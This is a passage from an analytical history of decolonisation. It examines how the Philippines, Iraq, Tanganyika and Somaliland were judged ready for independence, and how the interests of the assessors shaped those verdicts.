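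The farm and labour groups wanted to keep out Philippine goods and workers. Sugar, coconut oil and tobacco, which were among the islands' largest exports in 1920, entered the United States duty-free and competed with American crops. Filipinos could also move to the United States to work, and went mainly to Hawaii and California. It was awkward to shut out either the goods or the workers while the islands were American territory. Once the islands were independent, Congress could tax their exports and restrict their migrants as it did for any foreign country. The 1934 act limited Filipino immigration to fifty people a year even before independence.

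Wood, Forbes and Thompson had all treated the islands' dependence on the American market as a reason to delay independence, but American farmers now saw the same duty-free trade as a reason to grant it. In terms of the threshold model, the value of control had fallen, and for these farmers it was negative. The fall came from competition from Philippine sugar and coconut oil rather than from a revolt, so the case does not fit Ritsher's claim that rulers find the time ripe only after serious disorder.

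The evidence about readiness had changed much less than the verdict. Filipinos had thirteen more years' experience in office than in 1921, and because the mission had said they needed more time, a fair assessor should have become somewhat more confident. But two of the mission's objections had grown stronger. Losing the American market would hurt more in a depression, when other buyers were scarce, and the islands were in greater danger of attack because Japan had seized Manchuria in 1931. Wood and Forbes had warned against leaving the Philippines "a prey to any powerful nation". Japan invaded in December 1941, during the transition, while the islands were still under American sovereignty and American troops were defending them.

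## Iraq, 1929–1932: a ruler that gained by certifying early

In 1929 Britain decided that an independent Iraq would suit it better than a mandate. It had taken three former Ottoman provinces after the First World War, made Faisal their king in 1921, and governed through British advisers under League of Nations supervision. In 1927 Britain promised to propose Iraq for League membership in 1932 if the country made satisfactory progress, and in September 1929 it dropped that condition. Membership would end the mandate, so the League had to decide whether Iraq could stand alone, and Britain had to persuade the League that it could.

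For Britain, B, the value of continued control in the threshold model, was now negative, so it gained by declaring Iraq ready. William Rappard, a Swiss member of the commission that examined Britain's proposal to leave, instead treated the verdict as one against Britain's interest. Bentwich (1933) reports in *The Termination of the A Mandates* that Rappard called the story a striking episode in the history of liberty and welcomed so rare a concession by the strong to the weak.

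### What Britain would keep

Britain had arranged to keep what it valued in Iraq. Under *The Anglo-Iraqi Treaty of 1930*, signed in Baghdad on 30 June, Iraq promised Britain sites for air bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates for twenty-five years. In war, or under imminent threat of war, Britain could use Iraq's railways, rivers, ports and aerodromes. It could also keep forces at Hinaidi, near Baghdad, and at Mosul for up to five years. Iraq had to choose any foreign military instructors from among British subjects and equip its army with the same types of weapon as Britain's. After twenty years either side could ask for a new treaty, but the new treaty also had to protect British communications.

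The treaty would come into force only when Iraq joined the League. On the same day, Britain's responsibilities under the earlier treaties would "automatically and completely come to an end", and Iraq alone would be responsible for internal order. The treaty contained nothing about minorities because, according to Bentwich, two equal powers could not discuss such a question.

The treaty has no clause on oil, although The Spectator's *The Anglo-Iraq Treaty* (1930) listed the safety of the oilfields among the British interests that Iraq recognised. The Iraq Petroleum Company, which was partly British, already had an agreement to exploit the Mosul and Kirkuk fields and would pay Iraq at least £400,000 a year. A friendly government in Baghdad could protect that arrangement without British administrators. In her archival study *Getting Out of Iraq—in 1932* (2010), the historian Susan Pedersen concludes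 that Britain expected to keep its bases and its oil more cheaply this way, and outside the League's scrutiny. Bentwich, a former attorney-general of British-ruled Palestine, was broadly sympathetic to the policy but compared the military terms to those between a medieval suzerain and his client.

Iraqi pressure mattered as well. The conditional promise of 1927 had failed to satisfy nationalists, and keeping control despite their opposition would have been expensive for Britain. That is a respectable reason to leave, but an outsider could not infer from it whether the courts worked or the Kurds were safe.

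### The Permanent Mandates Commission

The Permanent Mandates Commission advised the League Council, which had the final say on the mandate. Eight of the Commission's eleven members in 1929 came from states that held colonies or mandates. All eleven sat as individual experts rather than as delegates. They included Lord Lugard, the British member, who had governed Nigeria, and Martial Merlin, who had governed French colonies in Africa and Asia.

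The Commission could not visit a mandate to establish facts, and it could not hear petitioners in person. The Council had rejected oral hearings in 1927 after the administering powers objected. Inhabitants had to send their petitions through the administering power, which added its own comments. Otherwise the members relied on written reports and on what they could learn by questioning an accredited representative, an official the administering power sent to Geneva.

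The principal witness to Iraq's readiness for self-rule was Sir Francis Humphrys, the British High Commissioner in Baghdad. He had also negotiated and signed the 1930 treaty, which would take effect if the League believed him.

The Commission's members questioned Humphrys hard. Lugard learned that 100 of the 756 officials in the Kurdish areas were not Kurds and knew no Kurdish. Julius Ruppel, the German member, pointed out that there were thirty-nine courts of first instance but only seven British judges to preside over them, and asked how those judges could secure justice in the rest. Humphrys replied that in future a British judge would supervise each of six districts. The Commission had no way to find out how much difference this would make to villagers with lawsuits.

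### How Britain managed the evidence

An inquiry in Iraq would have helped, and the League had experience with them, having sent a commission to examine the disputed frontier around Mosul before awarding the province to Iraq in 1925. According to Pedersen, British officials accepted the idea of a League inquiry into Iraq's fitness while they still wanted to delay its admission, but opposed one once they wanted admission quickly. An inquiry would have taken time and might have found problems, which mattered mainly to a government in a hurry.

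The Council asked instead for a special report on Iraq's progress since 1920, and Britain wrote it. Pedersen found that officials softened the text before it went to Geneva. The final report, as Bentwich summarises it, was impressive. Between 1920 and 1931 the number of senior British officials fell from 364 to 118, and Indian staff fell from 2,035 to 36. In 1930 the High Commissioner commented on only 9 per cent of the 450 ministerial resolutions he saw. Forty-six men had gained experience as ministers, though this was because governments kept falling.

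Figures like these show that Britain was withdrawing, but not how well Iraqis governed afterward. A ruler that wants to leave can produce them simply by sending its officials home. The same caution applies to Harrison's replacement of Americans in Manila.

British officials also lobbied members of the Commission privately. Pedersen's most damaging finding is that officials themselves doubted Iraq's readiness while their government was certifying it. These doubts are better evidence than the public assurances, since the officials who recorded them were writing against the case they had to make. However, civil servants do write cautious memoranda to protect themselves, and some may have thought Iraq unready but still believed Britain should leave.

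The Commission did not have these files, but several members suspected they were hearing only one side. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) record a long argument in June over what the members could honestly say. Pierre Orts, the Belgian member, thought the "façade seemed to be good" but wanted to know whether British support alone was holding the building up. Kurds, Assyrians, Chaldeans and Yazidis had petitioned because they feared what would follow Britain's departure. Orts argued that people who had to live beside the majority would not risk showing such mistrust unless they felt they were in grave danger.

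D. F. W. Van Rees, the Dutch vice-chairman, answered that only Britain knew enough to judge, so only Britain could take responsibility. He said the Commission could say only that it had found no serious objection. Rappard objected that if the members told the Council it could go ahead, they were fully responsible for that advice, and anyone who denied this was admitting that their work was useless.

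### The conditions of 1931

Lugard and Rappard persuaded their colleagues to settle the general conditions for ending any mandate before they judged Iraq, which made it harder to tailor the conditions to suit that case. The Council adopted the conditions on 4 September 1931 and called for "a searching investigation of each particular case". The Commission reported on Iraq that November, and its findings are in the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931).

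| Condition | The Commission's finding on Iraq | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A settled government and an administration able to run essential services | Met, as an assumption | Britain's statement, and no information against it |
| Ability to maintain territorial integrity and political independence | Met, if Iraq joined the League | League membership and the British alliance, since Iraq's own forces could not repel an invader |
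| Ability to keep the peace throughout the territory | Met, as an assumption | Humphrys's statement, and no information against it |
| Adequate finances for normal needs | Sound at present, but no opinion on the system's solidity | British information; the new currency was not yet in circulation |
| Laws and courts that give equal and regular justice to all | Met, subject to improvements and judicial guarantees | Britain admitted that the courts needed changes |

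The members admitted that they had had no chance to observe "at first hand" how Iraq's administration worked or in what spirit officials applied its laws. They treated the absence of contrary information as a reason to accept what Britain told them. That inference is sound only if bad news would probably have reached them. Since nearly all their news came from Britain, they might have received much the same information even if Iraq had not been ready.

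The finding on defence is odder still, because Iraq passed on the strength of Britain's promise to protect it. Wood and Forbes had treated the Philippines' lack of defences as an argument against independence, though the United States could also have solved that problem with an alliance if it had wanted to leave. The Commission had some reason for its approach, since few small states could have defended themselves alone in 1931. But a treaty that served Britain's interests also satisfied one of the five tests of Iraq's readiness for independence.

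Rappard saw a similar problem in the courts, where a new agreement would give Iraq more British judges than before. He asked Humphrys why Iraq needed them if it could stand alone. Humphrys thought the question unfair, because foreigners were giving up old legal privileges and needed a transitional arrangement.

A new state also had to give guarantees, most of which concerned outsiders. The Commission wanted effective protection for racial, linguistic and religious minorities, and freedom of conscience and worship. It also wanted legal protection for foreigners, freedom for foreign missions, respect for debts and rights acquired under the mandate, and the continuation of international conventions. It considered restoring the special privileges that foreigners had held in Ottoman courts, unless the Council had approved another arrangement. Bentwich thought it incongruous to restore them just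 as the League found a government capable of doing justice to everyone. In Iraq, the new judicial agreement made restoring them unnecessary.

To protect minorities, the Commission recommended that Iraq make a formal declaration under the League's guarantee. Members of the Council could raise violations, and disputes could go to the Permanent Court of International Justice. Some members had discussed stationing a League representative in Iraq, as the League did in Silesia, the region divided between Germany and Poland. Humphrys strongly opposed this, saying that Iraqis would see it as a slight on their sovereignty and that it would harden divisions between communities.

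### A house in Baghdad

The Commission had one piece of evidence that had not originated with a British official. Iraq's highest court had awarded Shia claimants some houses in Baghdad that were sacred to the Bahais, a small religious community. The vote was two to one, with the court's British president in the minority. The Bahais petitioned the League, and in March 1929 the Council asked Britain to redress the wrong. Britain agreed that the judgment was a miscarriage of justice.

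By November 1931 the Bahais had still not got the houses back. A committee in Baghdad had proposed that the government buy the houses and turn them into a dispensary, perhaps beside a public garden. The compensation would go to the people who held the property, not to the Bahais. According to League of Nations minutes from that month, Lugard asked whether parliament could pass an act to restore the houses, and Humphrys replied that no majority would vote for it. Humphrys guessed that he had taken part in more than a hundred consultations about the case.

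Humphrys also said that this was the only Iraqi judgment in eleven years whose justice the British government had questioned. If that was true, it counts in Iraq's favour, and a single property dispute is slight evidence about a whole legal system. But the case tested, as the official statistics did not, whether the government could secure justice for a tiny minority. It could not, even though Iraq badly wanted the League's good opinion in those months and Britain was still there to press it. Orts concluded that the government was not strong enough to make a majority respect a minority's rights. Rappard had said in June that after the mandate an injustice like this would not come to the League's notice.

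### A pledge in place of knowledge

A British promise persuaded the Commission in the end. Humphrys had told it in June that if Iraq proved unworthy of the League's confidence, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The members wrote in November that they could not have contemplated ending the mandate without this declaration.

Asking an informed but interested party to stand behind its word can be useful if the party loses something when it is wrong. A seller's guarantee is informative because the seller usually knows something about the goods and must pay if they fail. Humphrys named no sum, promised no action, and offered nobody a way to hold Britain to its word. The treaty he had signed also ended Britain's formal responsibilities on the day Iraq was admitted. A government that thought Iraq unready would have lost little by making the same pledge.

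The promise also helped the Commission, whose members could approve the proposal while putting the blame for any disaster on London. Bentwich called their report a study in "the gentle art of passing responsibility".

### What the other judges wanted

Italy demanded a share of Iraq's oil, and one route to it was the British Oil Development Company, a London firm with Italian investors that competed with the Iraq Petroleum Company. The firm petitioned the Commission three times in 1929 and 1930 about Iraq's petroleum. The Commission decided it could not examine the complaint because Britain reported that Iraqi courts could hear it. Iraq gave the firm a concession west of the Tigris in 1932, the year the League voted. Italian doubts about Iraq's fitness were hard to separate from Italy's interest in oil, although the timing of the concession does not prove a bargain.

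France had the opposite worry because it governed neighbouring Syria under another mandate. Merlin expected Iraq's example to make Arabs in Syria press harder for the same freedom. The French representative at Geneva said it would be "morally difficult" to refuse Syria what Iraq had received. French sceptics therefore had a reason to find Iraq unready regardless of conditions there. Anyone else whose country held colonies had the same reason to a lesser degree.

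All the League's members had a commercial interest too. The mandate system was meant to give them equal access to trade in these territories, and some commissioners wanted Iraq to keep that rule permanently. The Commission settled for equal trading terms during a transition, provided they were reciprocal. Britain, which would be Iraq's ally in any case, urged the Council to keep the transition short.

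The international body that replaced the ruler as assessor was still not the impartial judge Locke had wanted. But the interests at Geneva conflicted, which made the questioning sharper than it would have been in London. The Kurds and the Assyrians had no member of their own on either the Commission or the Council, so their leaders could only write letters. Soon after the November report, the Assyrians' religious and lay leaders asked that, if the League admitted Iraq, it help them emigrate or let them settle in Syria.

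The Council accepted the Commission's advice in January 1932, subject to the guarantees. Iraq made its declaration and joined the League on 3 October 1932.

### August 1933

The Assyrians in Iraq were Christians, mostly refugees from Turkey, and numbered about 40,000 according to Bentwich. Many of their men had served Britain in locally raised forces, which made them unpopular with Iraqi nationalists. Before the killings, the Commission had recommended settling the Assyrians together in Iraq. The Iraqi representative told a League sub-committee that there was not enough land, and the British representative agreed. After reading the official documents, Orts doubted that land was short, and he refused to endorse any other solution on the Commission's behalf.

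In July 1933 armed Assyrians crossed into Syria. Many later returned and fought against Iraqi troops. In August soldiers under General Bakr Sidqi murdered Assyrian prisoners, and Iraqi forces massacred people at the village of Simele. Qatar Digital Library's *Iraq. The Assyrian Crisis*, which describes a British file from the time, also lists looting and village burning around Dohuk. An Assyrian account in a League of Nations document (1933) blames the police, the army and some Kurdish and Arab tribes for killing women, children and old men left in the villages. The account is partisan, but the British file independently confirms that the army killed prisoners. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to about three thousand.

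The Otago Daily Times' *Assyrian Massacre* (1933) reported that Iraq asked the League Council to postpone its discussion and that the Council refused on 22 September. A month later, the Mandates Commission met to examine Britain's last report on the mandate, which had ended on the day Iraq joined the League. According to the League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-Fourth Session* (1933), the members agreed that events after that date were outside their powers. Leopoldo Palacios, the Spanish member, said that "to make a will, it was necessary to be alive", and that as far as Iraq was concerned the Commission had died in October 1932.

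Rappard feared that the public would see a bureaucracy that expressed humanitarian feelings while the law allowed it to and then became indifferent. Orts wanted to ask the British representative about the Assyrians, because Britain's moral responsibility had "outlived the mandate", but would not insist if he declined to answer. The chairman reported that King Faisal, who had died in September, had given his word of honour to settle the Bahai case, but nobody had yet done anything for the Bahais.

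In July 1934 Sir John Simon, the British foreign secretary, told the House of Commons that the Iraqi government was responsible for the Assyrians' security and relief (Hansard, 1934). That was correct in law, and it didn't strictly contradict Britain's pledge about moral responsibility. But it shows how little that pledge, on which the Commission had relied, obliged Britain to do.

### Were the sceptics right?

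Orts had asked in June 1931 what would happen to the minorities once Britain's departure gave the government a free hand. Ten months after admission, the army killed members of one of the communities whose petitions he had cited. Orts deserves credit for identifying both the danger and the people exposed to it, and more credit because he had only petitions and British reports to go on. Humphrys, who knew the country far better, assured the Commission in November 1931 that Moslems, Jews and Christians had lived together in amity for centuries.

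One atrocity cannot show by itself that Iraq was released too early. Most of the Commission's five conditions measured whether the state could function, and in August 1933 it was able to send an army north and crush its opponents. It did not show restraint, which the Commission had relied on the guarantees to secure. Later events are stronger evidence against the judgment that the state could function. Bakr Sidqi overthrew the government in 1936, in the first of several coups. In 1941 Britain invaded after another coup, invoking its treaty rights to move troops across the country.

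It is also unclear that a longer mandate would have saved the Assyrians. British aircraft had bombed Kurdish and tribal rebels in the 1920s, so minorities had not been living under peaceful protection. Britain's use of Assyrian soldiers had helped make the Assyrians hated, and British forces still in Iraq in August 1933 did not prevent the massacre. A longer mandate would also have withheld self-government from Iraqis who wanted it and had committed no crime. Bentwich wrote that a people "at all civilised prefers self-government to good government". He did not consider which people this meant, and the Kurds had been sending the League many petitions for a government of their own.

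This suggests that the Council's question was flawed, because it called for one answer for the whole country when independence offered the Arab majority a great deal and exposed the Assyrians to serious danger. A better-informed assessor might well have kept the date of 1932 and changed the terms. Before voting, the League could have required Iraq to settle the Bahai case as a test of its promises and sent surveyors to find out whether there was land for the Assyrians. It could also have insisted on a resident representative. Humphrys's objection to a foreign supervisor was fair, and one official could hardly have stopped an army. But a representative could have reported the growing tension in the summer of 1933 without depending on Baghdad or London for facts.

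A visit would have helped with some of this, and the United Nations later gave its visiting missions the access that the Commission lacked. But better information would not have been enough, since Orts and Rappard already had well-founded fears and the Commission still recommended approval. A refusal would have been hard to enforce because the League had no troops or administrators to govern Iraq if Britain refused to stay. The League could still bargain over admission, which Britain needed to bring the 1930 treaty into force and Iraq needed to end the mandate. Both governments therefore had reason to meet further conditions until Iraq was admitted on 3 October 1932.

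## Tanganyika, 1954–1961: an outside mission and the case for fixed dates

In 1954 the United Nations sent four people to inspect Tanganyika, a trust territory that Britain governed under an agreement with the United Nations. Three of the four proposed a timetable for self-government within twenty to twenty-five years. Britain replied that the country would not be ready by then. Tanganyika became independent on 9 December 1961, seven years after the visit.

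Germany had ruled Tanganyika before the First World War, and Britain had held it as a mandate between the wars. In 1955 about 8 million Africans, 80,000 Asians and 22,000 Europeans lived there. Britain's stake included the careers of some 2,800 European officials and the land it had granted to settlers. Britain also had to consider how a promise to Tanganyika would sound in neighbouring Kenya, where more Europeans had settled.

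### A council of rulers and critics

The United Nations Charter divided the Trusteeship Council's seats equally between states that governed trust territories and states that did not. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Fifteenth Session Official Records* (1955) lists the administering powers as Australia, Belgium, Britain, France, New Zealand and the United States. China (then represented by the government on Taiwan), El Salvador, Haiti, India, Syria and the Soviet Union held the other six seats. A proposal needed a majority, so either half could block the other by voting together. This was a better balance than on the League's commission, but the commissioners had sat as individuals, while the Council's members represented governments and took instructions from them.

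Each year the administering power submitted a report and sent an official to answer questions about it, much as Humphrys had done for Iraq. The Council had two sources of evidence that the League's commission had lacked. Inhabitants could petition the United Nations directly, and some travelled to New York to speak. The Council also sent a visiting mission to the territory about every three years.

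The mission that went to Tanganyika in 1954 also visited Ruanda-Urundi, the Belgian trust territory next door, where it received anonymous petitions and summarised them without identifying the writers. In the UN Trusteeship Council debate of 8 March 1955, the Belgian representative, Pierre Ryckmans, complained that this had confirmed the petitioners' fears of reprisals. He may have been right, but Iraqis with similar fears had been required to send their petitions to the League through the British administration.

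Ryckmans had a better point about the shortness of the visit. The mission had spent three weeks in Ruanda-Urundi, which none of its members had seen before, and had then advised Belgium on everything from the composition of councils to the date of independence. The UK government had said much the same of an earlier mission to Tanganyika, which reached its conclusions "after a necessarily brief visit". A mission also could not make anyone follow its advice.

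### Three members and their chairman

Hansard (1955) lists the members of the 1954 mission as Reid of New Zealand (chairman), Eguizabal of El Salvador, Jaipal of India and Mason Sears of the United States. All four also represented their countries on the Council, so they would later help judge their own report.

The mission gathered facts about land disputes from British district commissioners and heard from the Tanganyika African National Union (TANU), Nyerere's nationalist party. When its members asked the governor about a timetable, he told them to raise it in London. There the colonial secretary told Eguizabal that Britain opposed any timetable. According to Jaipal, the secretary's manner left no room for discussion.

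Eguizabal, Jaipal and Sears recommended a timetable anyway, with intermediate dates. Jaipal defended it in the Council, where he confirmed the figure of twenty to twenty-five years and noted that paragraph 431 of the report allowed for changes as circumstances required. Reid dissented from all the main political recommendations.

The three in the majority also wanted to change the Legislative Council, whose members the governor appointed. Britain was introducing "parity", under which Africans, Asians and Europeans would each hold a third of the seats not reserved for officials. There were about 360 Africans for every European, so parity gave each European about 360 times the representation of an African. The three would have kept parity for three years and then added more African members.

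Each member's government had some interest in the answer. India opposed colonial rule everywhere, so Jaipal's support for a timetable is unsurprising. But he also said that Tanganyika's Asians, many of them of Indian descent, must "resign themselves to the inevitable increase of African political influence", a message they were unlikely to welcome. New Zealand governed Western Samoa, so Reid's dissent suited its interests as an administering power, though it gave Samoa independence only three weeks after Tanganyika's. Sears had the most to lose by agreeing with the majority, because the United States was Britain's ally and governed its own trust territory in the Pacific, where it tested nuclear weapons. His support is therefore the best evidence of the four that a fair-minded visitor could find a timetable reasonable.

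### Britain's forecast

On 25 February 1955, according to the UN Trusteeship Council record, Jaipal asked Grattan-Bellew, Britain's special representative for Tanganyika, why the proposal had alarmed Europeans and some Asians. Grattan-Bellew answered that they knew "in the light of experience" that the country would not be ready in twenty to twenty-five years. He did not say what experience he meant or when the country would be ready.

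The British delegation named two conditions, which Jaipal repeated in his reply. Tanganyika needed many educated people who could run the government, and it needed to develop its resources. Britain controlled much of the progress on both. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Conditions in Tanganyika* (1955), a summary of the debate, Grattan-Bellew says that 112 students from the territory were at Makerere, the university college in Uganda, and 50 more were due to go. The plan had been to have 200 there by 1956. If 50 a year had gone and all of them had joined the government, replacing 2,800 European officials would have taken 56 years.

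This does not prove that Britain kept the numbers low on purpose. Grattan-Bellew blamed a shortage of money and of pupils with enough schooling, and said the government was studying plans for a university. Still, anyone who based a forecast on this rate would have mistaken the effect of a British budget decision for a fact about Africans.

He also told the Council that the overwhelming majority accepted parity, but agreed under questioning that there had been no referendum. He based this claim on a committee that had toured the territory, on the local press and political associations, and on conversations in which villagers would have had to voice any disagreement to the district officers who governed them.

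### Did the mission listen too much to TANU?

Alan Lennox-Boyd, the colonial secretary, told the House of Commons on 9 March that the timetable was "wholly unacceptable". He quoted his government's official comment that "the accumulated substructure of error tends to vitiate the whole report". He also accused the mission of overemphasising TANU and neglecting chiefs, elected councils and the much larger body of African opinion outside the party.

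This argument had some merit, because Nyerere and his colleagues had founded TANU only in July 1954, shortly before the mission arrived, and nobody could have known how many of the territory's 8 million people TANU spoke for. However, Lennox-Boyd admitted that he could not say how the mission had divided its time. Jaipal replied that the mission had recorded every view it was given and could hardly record the views of people it had not met.

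Many of Britain's preferred witnesses owed their positions to the government, which weakened their testimony. The government also barred its employees from political activity, so many educated Africans could not speak for TANU. Even Reid thought Britain might relax that rule for junior staff in the smaller towns.

The UN Trusteeship Council heard a witness from each side. Sir Charles Phillips led an organisation of the appointed members of the Legislative Council and said it represented the people as far as conditions allowed. According to the Trusteeship Council's record for 4 March, he said that only about 20,000 inhabitants were truly indigenous and all the rest, including nearly all the Africans, were immigrants. Dorsinville, the Haitian representative, asked him whether the minority or the majority should determine the territory's future. Phillips replied that this would be settled once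 Tanganyika was self-governing and everyone was capable of expressing a wish, and that he could not say how long that would take.

Nyerere spoke three days later and was more conciliatory than he would be in 1960, when he made his remark about the stolen jacket. According to Dorsinville's summary of his evidence, he accepted equal representation for a transitional period and wanted an African majority after a reasonable time. He asked Britain to define what it meant by independence, and he protested against immigration and the transfer of land to settlers.

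Delegates on both sides then used Nyerere as evidence. The Chinese representative said that Nyerere had brilliantly demonstrated a potential in the inhabitants that Britain underestimated. Reid said that the attitude of leaders like Nyerere to foreign investment proved their political maturity, but he still opposed setting a date. One able man is weak evidence about a whole country, but if Reid really believed this, he should have become slightly more confident that African leaders could govern. His speech shows no sign that he did.

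TANU won seventy of the seventy-one seats in the 1960 elections, which suggests that the mission had listened to the right people. However, the result does not show how much support the party had in 1954, and attention from the United Nations probably helped it grow.

### Washington disowns its own member

Britain and Belgium protested to the State Department about Sears. In *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Key)*, Key wrote in April 1955 that Sears had backed the timetable as an individual. The department had then instructed Sears to tell the Council that his government thought the timetable neither realistic nor practical for Tanganyika. According to Key, Sears wanted to make friends with Africans even if it irritated European allies, while the department wanted African friends without alienating the allies.

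Sears carried out the instruction on 25 February. He said that he had taken a somewhat different view as a member of the mission, but that his government considered a timetable too rigid unless a territory was already close to self-government. He explained that progress was hard to estimate and that some territories might be ready before their target date.

Nobody in Washington seems to have gone back to Tanganyika for better evidence. American policy on trust territories was a compromise between the State, Defense and Interior departments, and Defense and Interior had responsibilities in the Pacific. In April Sears told an Interior official, presumably in response to a fear someone had raised, that it was ridiculous to think his support for timetables in Africa would lead others to apply them to the Pacific Islands. The American government could not make Sears change his mind, but it could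 take away his vote, so a mission whose members were also diplomats had little independence.

France and Belgium also spoke against setting a date. Reid went further and said he could not see how to calculate a timetable that was not "a fraud on the indigenous inhabitants", because political independence without economic independence would exist only on paper. He accused his three colleagues of usurping the Council's functions. With Britain, this made five of the six administering powers, so the timetable had no realistic chance of a majority. Lennox-Boyd reported in Hansard for 4 May 1955 that the Council had not endorsed the mission's major political recommendations, in particular the timetable.

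A year later the Council accepted a weaker version. According to *Letter From the Representative at the Trusteeship Council (Sears)*, the American delegation had asked Britain only to consider intermediate targets, such as adding perhaps three Africans to the Legislative Council after three years. The British representative opposed this "almost angrily", but the recommendation passed with American support in April 1956. Sears called timetables a "sacrosanct subject" at the Colonial Office.

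Britain was much happier with the next mission, chaired by Dorsinville in 1957. In the UN Trusteeship Council's *Twenty-first Session Official Records* (1958), Sir Andrew Cohen of the British delegation praised its report as thorough and objective, adding that he did not say so because the mission had generally endorsed British policy. The report may well have been better than the previous mission's. However, Britain refused when a majority of the mission recommended that voters should no longer have to choose a candidate of each race. Cohen also repeated that Tanganyika would have self-government "when it was ready for it".

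### Every forecast was too late

| Who made the estimate | Estimate | Year implied |
|---|---|---|
| Grattan-Bellew for Britain, February 1955 | Not ready in 20 to 25 years | After 1975–1980 |
| Majority of the 1954 mission | Self-government within 20 to 25 years | 1975–1980 at the latest |
| French representative, March 1955 | Perhaps 25 years, "even taking an optimistic view" | About 1980 |
| British ministers and governors, January 1959 | Provisional planning date | About 1970 |
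| What happened | Independence | December 1961 |

The mission was less wrong than Britain because it set an outer limit and allowed for changes. But its members, whom Britain considered reckless, still expected the process to take about three times as long as it did.

The table compares forecasts with the date of independence, not the date of readiness. Britain may have released Tanganyika too early, and by Britain's own two conditions it did, since the country still had few graduates in 1961 and was short of capital. The Citizen's *TZ@60* reports that Nyerere, then prime minister, visited the United States that July and discussed American help in financing a three-year development plan.

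The main change by then was that control had become less valuable to Britain. TANU had shown that it could win elections, so governing against it would have been expensive, and from late 1959 the British government wanted to leave most of Africa quickly. The number of educated Tanganyikans had also grown, but hardly enough to explain the change from "not in twenty-five years" to "now".

Tanganyika's record after independence is mixed. In January 1964 the army mutinied, and Nyerere had to ask for British troops to restore order. The following year he made the country a one-party state. But the country avoided civil war and military rule, and Nyerere gave up the presidency peacefully in 1985. Tanganyika was ready by the standard of keeping the peace among its more than 120 tribes, which was one of Britain's worries in 1955, but not by the standard of competitive democracy, which Britain had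 hardly practised there either.

### What a date is supposed to do

The General Assembly, in which every member state had a vote, had been asking for dates since 1952. The United Nations' *Article 76*, an official survey of practice under the Charter, sets out the sequence. The Assembly first invited the administering powers to estimate how long each trust territory would need, except Somaliland, which already had a date. In 1953 it noted that they had not done so and repeated the request. In 1954 it urged them to build up representative bodies, partly to make an approximate date easier to determine. Jaipal argued that the mission had offered its own estimate only because Britain would not.

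When a binding date for self-rule is fixed in advance, nobody has to certify that the territory is ready, so an assessor's stake cannot distort that judgment. Whoever chooses the date may also have a stake, but they choose it publicly and years ahead, and the ruler cannot add a new requirement each time the territory meets the last one.

Jaipal thought a date would calm nationalists, who would know they were going to win, and would encourage the three races to work together. Tarazi of Syria said it would spur the British as well as the Africans. His argument is the more important one if the ruler controls the schools, because a ruler who trains nobody can stay longer under an open-ended condition but leaves behind a visible failure if the date is fixed.

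Grattan-Bellew replied that any date would be arbitrary. He argued that people would be frustrated if Britain missed it and discouraged if Britain chose a distant one to be safe. He added that a fixed date was very hard to change and that trying to change it would unsettle the economy. His objection about missing the date assumes that Britain would be free to miss it, which a binding date would prevent. His fear for the economy was more reasonable, since investors might well hesitate if they did not know who would govern in twenty years. The 1957 mission found no evidence that political development was keeping outside capital away, but Britain had not yet announced a date.

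Ryckmans predicted that some traditional chiefs would use a date to stall, resisting reform until the Europeans left and then returning to the old ways. The French representative would accept a date only when a territory was almost ready and the date rested on certainties. This approach would be safe, but it would do little about an assessor with a stake in continued control, who would still decide when the territory was almost ready.

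In hindsight, the American objection was the best. If Britain had adopted the mission's timetable, it could have told Nyerere in 1960 that everyone had agreed on 1975. A ruler who wants to stay can easily treat a latest date as an earliest one. The remedy is to state in the timetable that independence may come sooner but not later.

Paragraph 431 raises the opposite problem, because if Britain could revise the timetable whenever circumstances changed, it would again be judging readiness. A flexible timetable would still have had some value, since Britain would have had to explain each delay against a published target.

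The earlier model of a hundred wards gives a rough idea of when a fixed date is worth its risks. If the date came immediately, it would release the fifty unready wards too, doing 150 units of harm at 3 units each. A ruler who never lets anyone go does 100 units, and an assessor with a moderate stake does 70. A fixed date does less harm than permanent refusal only if more than sixty of the hundred wards are ready when it comes.

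A fixed date is therefore a poor replacement for an assessor who is only somewhat biased. It makes sense when no evidence would persuade the assessor, or when setting the date prompts enough preparation to raise the number who are ready. Britain in 1955 looked rather like an assessor whom no evidence would persuade, since Grattan-Bellew named no achievement within twenty-five years that would have changed his answer.

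### Somaliland's ten years

The United Nations had already set a fixed date for Somaliland, a former Italian colony that Britain had occupied during the war. In 1949 the General Assembly decided that the territory would become independent after ten years of trusteeship, and Italy took over the administration in 1950. The ten-year term came from a bargain over a defeated power's colonies rather than a calculation of how long Somalis would need. Jaipal pointed out that Britain had voted for this much shorter period but objected to any target for Tanganyika. Britain had much less to lose from a date in a territory that Italy would govern.

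By 1956 preparation was well behind schedule. Italy told the Council that the new state would probably not balance its budget after December 1960 and would need four to five million dollars a year in aid for some time. Negotiations over the frontier with Ethiopia had made little progress. Clashes between tribes continued, and the Council thought education was developing more slowly than the constitution.

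The date drew outside attention. According to the United Nations survey, the approaching deadline led members of the General Assembly to discuss conditions in the territory "with some urgency". The president of the World Bank had been reluctant to send a mission because his staff were too busy, but the Council pressed him, and a mission spent over five weeks there in the spring of 1956. Italy had no reason to hide the expected deficit, since admitting it could no longer prolong Italian rule and might bring in money. If independence had depended on readiness, the same figures would have been an argument for Italy to stay.

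But the deadline could not settle the frontier, because Ethiopia had to agree to it and was under no deadline. Somaliland became independent on 1 July 1960, five months early, and joined the former British protectorate to its north to form the Somali Republic. The republic fought Ethiopia over the border in 1964. It also held competitive elections, and in 1967 its first president lost office and left peacefully. The army seized power in 1969, and the state collapsed in 1991.

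The coup and the collapse came so long after independence that neither is good evidence that a few more years of Italian rule would have helped. Critics of fixed dates have more direct evidence in the unsettled border and the deficit, because people knew about both in 1956. Extending the trusteeship would have given Italy more time to work on them, but it would also have made the promise to Somalis conditional again. The United Nations could instead have kept the date and also fixed the aid and a procedure for settling the border, so that Italy, the donors and Ethiopia had deadlines too.

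## The United Nations dispute over who may declare a territory self-governing

Most colonies were not trust territories, so the United Nations could not send visiting missions to them as it did to Tanganyika. Chapter XI of the UN Charter, signed in 1945, covered them instead. It applied to territories whose peoples had "not yet attained a full measure of self-government", and the governing states promised to develop it. Article 73(e) added one duty that outsiders could check, which was to send the Secretary-General regular statistics on economic, social and educational conditions. *Political decolonization and self-determination* (Hillebrink, 2007) explains that the drafters deliberately left political conditions out of this requirement. They also did not say who would decide when the duty to report began or ended.

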